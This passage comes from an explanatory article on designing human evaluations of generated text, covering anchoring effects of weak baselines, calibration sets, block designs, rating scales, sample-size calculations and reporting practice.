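| Bad response to another prompt in the same category | 73.8% |
| One good and one bad | about 73% |
| Good response from a different category | 72.4% |

(The figure for one good and one bad example is a weighted average of the results for the five categories.) The differences are small, given the baseline's 95% interval of ±2.1 points. They nearly disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each response, which gave 81.5% with no example and 81.7% with a bad one. The example may have helped single scores by reducing noise or by breaking ties, which occurred on 20.4% of prompts when no example was given.

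Lail and Markham report only how often the judge picked the right response, which can't show whether the bad example raised the judge's scores. The judge scored all four responses to a prompt with the same example, so if the example added a point to every score, the winner wouldn't change. Showing the judge a bad text with its score is close to the experiment proposed earlier for separating numeric anchoring from contrast. Comparing the average scores with and without the example would show which effect was stronger.

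## How should an evaluation choose and report its baselines?

Including very good and very bad texts helps raters decide how to use a scale, but it can make similar systems harder to tell apart. Cooper and Yamagishi, who narrowed the range of quality in their speech tests, advise using a narrow range to find differences between systems of similar quality. They warn that this may substantially lower the scores of the worst systems in the test, even if those systems are fairly good. A narrow range can also make a small difference look large.

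The International Telecommunication Union puts more weight on the extremes in its standard for MUSHRA listening tests, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). It requires at least two anchors in every test, on the grounds that suitable anchors keep listeners' use of the scale stable.

Researchers who can run two rounds of rating can first have raters score all the systems alongside very good and very bad texts, which gives a rough idea of how good each system is. New raters can then compare only the best few systems, which gives a more reliable order at the top. Scores from the two rounds don't belong in the same column of a table, because the raters saw different sets of texts.

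### Matching the baseline to the claim

To show that a new system beats an existing one, researchers should have raters compare it directly with the best available version of the existing system. Adding a very weak system costs money and may hide the difference between the two. Researchers who need to rank many systems against the same baseline should probably choose a mid-ranked one, though the evidence for this comes from tests with language models as judges.

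If researchers want to claim that a system writes nearly as well as people, raters need to see human texts for the same inputs in the same task. The gap between GPT-2's stories and human ones became clear only when crowdworkers saw both. Researchers should also decide in advance how small a gap counts as "nearly as well", because a study with few or careless raters can easily miss a real difference.

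The ITU's rules for audio tests don't let organisers accept a finding of no difference unless they show that the test was sensitive enough to find one. For stories, researchers could include lightly damaged human texts, such as one with a sentence moved to the wrong place, and check that raters score them lower than the originals. Gibberish wouldn't be a useful check because even a very insensitive test would pick it out.

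Beating other systems doesn't show that users would find the text acceptable, because the best of ten systems may still be too poor to use. To test acceptability, researchers need to either give raters a description of what an acceptable text must achieve or measure whether the text does its job, for example by checking whether people who read a generated summary of a report can answer questions about the report. The second approach, called *extrinsic evaluation*, takes more time and money than asking for ratings, and van der Lee and colleagues found it in only three of the papers they surveyed from 2018.

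### What a very weak baseline is good for

A very weak baseline can show whether raters give bad text low scores. If they give a story from a trigram model 3.5 out of 5 for coherence, then a 4 for another system is weak evidence that its stories are coherent, and there is a problem with the question or the raters.

Researchers can also use a deliberately damaged baseline to identify careless raters. In audio tests, ITU excludes a listener who, on more than 15% of the test items, scores the mid-quality anchor (a filtered copy of the original) above 90 out of 100, or who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15%. But if over a quarter of the listeners score the anchor above 90 for some item, the filtering may not have damaged that recording much, so nobody should be excluded for their scores on it. People who evaluate text could adopt the same exception, since a deliberately damaged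 text may also be less bad than the researchers intended.

Excluding raters has its own risks. Van der Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which removing people who failed attention checks changed the sample's demographics, and in which the checks themselves led people to make less effort or give answers they thought would look good.

Knowles and Lo recommend keeping quality checks separate from the texts being evaluated, so that the checks are unlikely to influence the real scores. One way is to put the damaged text at the end of the batch and stop raters from changing earlier answers. This protects only each rater's first batch, because anyone who takes a second one has already read the damaged text. Another way is to use a check without bad text, such as an item that tells the rater to select 2. That shows whether raters read the instructions, but not whether they can recognise a bad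 story.

Beating a very weak baseline doesn't show that a system is good, or that it is better than its serious competitors. It also doesn't show that the evaluation would detect a small difference.

### Practice texts

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend giving raters very good and very bad practice examples of text. Similarly, the ITU makes training compulsory in MUSHRA audio tests and wants listeners to hear the full range of quality they will meet in the test. Both recommendations come from people with experience of such tests, but neither document reports an experiment that compares scores with and without the practice items.

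Practice texts take little effort to include, but near-gibberish among them could affect later scores just as a very weak baseline could. It therefore seems safer to choose practice texts that cover about the same range of quality as the main task. For similar reasons, the ITU prefers listening-test anchors with the same kinds of fault as the systems being tested. If those systems all write fluently, a summary that omits the main finding would be a better low example than a string of random words.

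### Calibration sets

A *calibration set* is a set of texts that every rater scores, so researchers can see how each person uses the scale. WMT collected calibration sets for six language pairs in 2022. Each contained up to 100 translated segments (mostly single sentences), which raters scored from 0 to 100.

Knowles and Lo found large differences between raters who scored the same translations in the same order. One English-to-Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another used only 13 different scores, nearly all of them close to marks on the slider, while others used more than 40. One rater gave every segment a score between 83 and 87.

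Z-scores can magnify noise for a rater like that. The scores between 83 and 87 have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a one-point difference, which on some screens is about six pixels of slider movement, becomes about 1.3 standard deviations.

Raters also disagreed about which translations were better, and rescaling their scores cannot fix that. The median rank correlation between two raters ranged from 0.14 for English-to-Chinese to 0.48 for English-to-Czech.

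If each rater's mean and standard deviation are calculated from the calibration set, the other texts in a batch can't distort the z-scores, as they could at WMT. When each batch was standardised separately, the rank correlation between one person's raw scores and z-scores fell as low as 0.76.

Calibration adds proportionally less work when each rater scores more segments. The median English-to-Chinese rater scored another 3,600 segments, so the 100 calibration segments were under 3% of the total. For English to Japanese, the median was 800 and the share was 11%. Knowles and Lo suggest choosing the calibration texts by hand to represent the whole evaluation, including human translations and both strong and weak systems. A set with only excellent and terrible texts would give little information about how people score the ones in between.

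In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), Licht, Gao and colleagues used a calibration set to compare scores from raters of different languages. They evaluated translation between English and 14 other languages, with different raters for each. All the raters also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human one. The set contained 200 pairs for each score from 1 to 5, which several people had agreed on in earlier evaluations.

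The correction shifts all of a language's scores by the same amount. If the agreed average for the calibration set is 3.0 and the raters for one language give it 3.2, they are 0.2 points too generous, so the researchers subtract 0.2 from that language's scores. The raters for Bulgarian to English were harsh, so the correction raised the average from 3.70 to 4.19.

Nobody knows the true quality of each system, so Licht and colleagues checked the corrected scores against a version of BLEU. The correlation rose from 0.797 to 0.854 across both directions of translation. This supports the correction only moderately, because BLEU is a poor guide to quality across languages. The increase from 0.897 to 0.946 for translation into English is more convincing, because BLEU compared all of those translations with the same English sentences.

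Corrections of more than 0.5 points tended to go too far. A plain shift can also push a score off the scale: adding 0.3 to a 4.8 gives 5.1. For an upward shift of α on a five-point scale, Licht and colleagues therefore suggest

corrected score = x + tanh(α) × tanh(5 − x)

where x is the uncorrected score and tanh is a function that stays close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1. With α = 0.3, a score of 3 becomes 3.28 and a score of 4.8 becomes 4.86.

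Calibration might also help to compare evaluations that used different baselines, though neither pair of researchers at WMT nor Licht's team tested this. Whether it helps would depend on when people score the calibration texts. If they do so before the main task, their calibration scores can't reflect a bad system that they haven't seen yet. If the calibration texts are mixed into the main task, a baseline that makes raters more generous should raise those scores too, and the correction would remove at least part of the effect. But even 100 extra texts, let alone 1,000, would add a lot to what raters see, and might reduce the baseline's influence by outnumbering its texts.

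### Who should rate which outputs

Riley and colleagues tested several ways of dividing rating work among raters. They used WMT 2022 translations from 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, for which three professional translators had marked the errors in every output. They drew different subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller evaluations and checked how often the results were consistent.

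Their measure, *stable ranking probability*, is the proportion of pairs of evaluations with the same design in which the second evaluation confirms the first. The second confirms the first if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first comes out in the same order in the second, whether or not the difference is significant again. A single reversal counts as a failure.

By this definition, an evaluation that finds no significant differences is always confirmed, so an insensitive design could look stable. However, Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen other measures, and the same designs did better on all of them.

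Stability improved most when the same rater scored every system's output for a given document, one output at a time. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs freely. Giving each rater an equal number of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less.

Riley and colleagues found that equal workloads made the English-to-German rankings more stable, but the English-to-Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. They still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce differences between raters. Z-scores helped most when the outputs had been assigned freely and made less difference when one rater had scored them all. With a fixed budget, collecting one rating per document worked better than collecting two ratings each for half as many documents.

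The raters were experts, and the results cover the order of systems, not their scores. A stable ranking can also be wrong. If every simulated evaluation included the same very weak baseline, any bias it caused would be in all of them, and the ranking would still look stable.

Knowles and Lo consider this design impractical for WMT because raters would get tired of seeing the same sentences repeatedly. The English-to-German documents had up to ten segments, so a rater with one document and 15 systems could have to read 150 translations of the same ten segments. Having one rater score everything removes differences between raters, but the rater would also compare each translation with the ones they remembered, which showing one output at a time was supposed to limit.

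### Balanced batches and separate groups

When there are too many systems for one rater, researchers can use a *block design*, which controls which systems appear together. Seven systems, for example, fit into seven batches of three:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

Every system appears in three batches, and every pair of systems shares exactly one batch. If G is a very weak baseline, each other system appears with it once. No system gets an advantage from appearing with G more often, provided all the batches use the same documents and each rater does only one batch. G can still influence scores, and its influence may be uneven.

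The alternative is to give each system its own group of raters. Van der Lee and colleagues prefer this when there are many systems and the order in which people see them is likely to matter. But differences between the groups can look like differences between the systems, as the repeated runs by Karpinska and colleagues showed.

Using separate groups also takes many more raters. Suppose two systems differ by 0.3 points, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of the variance comes from some raters being more generous than others. If each rater scores ten texts from one system, about 98 raters in total are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each rater scores ten texts from each system, about 14 are needed, because differences in generosity cancel out when the same person rates both systems.

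An evaluation should have the same people rate both systems if it aims to find out which is better. Separate groups are worth the expense if it aims to find out what score a system would get from people who haven't seen the other system's output.

### Defining the points on the scale

Another remedy is to tell raters what each score means. Licht and colleagues developed XSTS, a scale for translations that describes how closely two sentences match in meaning and gives examples for every point. A 2, for instance, covers pairs in which an important detail differs, such as "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James".

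They compared it with a plain five-point quality scale and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. Average kappa over six languages, in both translation directions, was 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for the plain scale. The improvement wasn't consistent, and for Indonesian to English, kappa was 0.12 with XSTS and 0.50 with the plain scale.

The definitions may not be the only reason for the higher average. XSTS asks only about meaning, not fluency, and this experiment used a four-point version, which gives people fewer ways to disagree. A later study with a five-point version confirmed the findings. The experiment also doesn't show whether definitions protect scores from the influence of a bad baseline, because it didn't vary the other texts.

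Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven-point scales with clear verbal labels, and several questions for each quality instead of one. But *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025) reports evidence that evenly spaced labels may distort how people use a scale, so that equal steps in score no longer correspond to equal steps in quality. In Zieliński's listening test, labels also did not prevent a large shift in the middle of the scale.

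An easier measure is to tell raters that they don't have to use the whole scale. In its sample instructions, ITU tells listeners that the worst recording in the test need not be graded "bad". This is aimed at range-equalizing bias, but ITU doesn't report how well it works.

### An experiment to measure the effect

Researchers can test whether a very weak baseline changes their results. Suppose their target system is a story generator, and they want to know whether rating its stories alongside stories from a trigram model raises its coherence score on a scale from 1 to 5.

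They randomly assign raters to two groups, and everyone scores the same ten stories from the target system. One group also scores five trigram stories, while the other scores five stories from an ordinary system so that both groups do the same amount of work. Each rater sees one of these extra stories before the first target story, because a trigram story can't affect scores already given.

The groups must be alike in every other way. Both should work on the same days and see the same practice texts and attention checks, none of which should be near-gibberish. Researchers shouldn't exclude people for giving a trigram story a high score, because they could apply that rule to only one of the groups.

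The main result is the difference between the target system's average scores in the two groups. These should be raw scores, since z-scores could hide the shift.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points, with a standard deviation of σ and a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

independent ratings of the target system. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.3, that is about 175.

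Ten ratings from one person aren't independent, because a generous rater tends to give ten generous scores. Multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ corrects for this, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs about 490 ratings, or 49 raters. The total of 98 raters across both groups is close to the 100 or more that most designs need, according to research cited by van der Lee and colleagues.

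An experiment of this size can't rule out small effects. Its 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.21 points on either side of the estimate, so an observed shift of 0.05 would be compatible with a true shift anywhere from −0.16 to 0.26.

### Does the gap between two systems change too?

A shift in the target system's score doesn't matter much for choosing between systems if its rival's score shifts equally. To check whether it does, both groups also score ten stories from the rival. Suppose the target averages 3.4 and the rival 3.0 without the trigram stories, while the target averages 3.7 and the rival 3.5 with them. Both scores have gone up, but the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2.

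An estimated change in the gap between two systems' scores is less certain than an estimated shift in one system's score, because it combines four averages instead of two. With independent ratings, detecting a change of 0.3 takes about 1,400 ratings in total for the gap, compared with 350 for one system's score.

If each person rates both systems, their generosity cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. The table applies when raters differ in generosity but not in how strongly they prefer one system to the other. If the strength of their preference varies too, the experiment needs more raters.

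| Effect to detect | Raters per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3-point shift in the target's score | 49 | 490 |
| 0.15-point shift in the target's score | 196 | 1,960 |
| 0.3-point change in the gap | 28 | 560 |
| 0.15-point change in the gap | 112 | 2,240 |

(The ratings exclude the five extra stories per person.) For an effect of the same size, testing the gap takes more ratings but fewer people, because each person gives twice as many ratings. The change in the gap may well be smaller than the shift in either score. If the target rises by 0.3 points and the rival by 0.15, the gap changes by 0.15, and detecting that takes four times as many raters as detecting a change of 0.3.

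Statisticians call this a test for an interaction between group and system. The ITU describes the same analysis to check whether differences between audio systems vary between laboratories, and advises keeping group sizes within 10% of each other. For evaluations of text, van der Lee and colleagues recommend a *mixed-effects model*, which can also account for differences between individual stories. They advise researchers who are testing a specific hypothesis to publish it and the planned analysis before collecting ratings.

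### What to report

ITU wants reports of listening tests to contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the code for making any unusual anchor. For text, researchers can simply publish the baseline's outputs. A report on a text evaluation should include:

- **Everything the raters saw:** all systems and human references, examples in the instructions, practice texts, attention checks and any scores or labels shown with them.
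- **The composition of the batches:** how researchers assigned outputs to raters, the order of the texts, and how often each system appeared with each baseline.
- **Raw and standardised scores:** both sets of averages, and whether the baselines and attention checks contributed to the means and standard deviations used for standardising.
- **Results without each baseline:** scores, rankings and correlations with automatic measures, recalculated after removing one baseline at a time.

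Recalculating a ranking without a baseline can reveal that the ranking is unstable, as it did for WMT, but it can't undo the baseline's effect on how people rated the other systems. Finding out what those systems would have scored without the baseline requires new ratings from people who never saw it.
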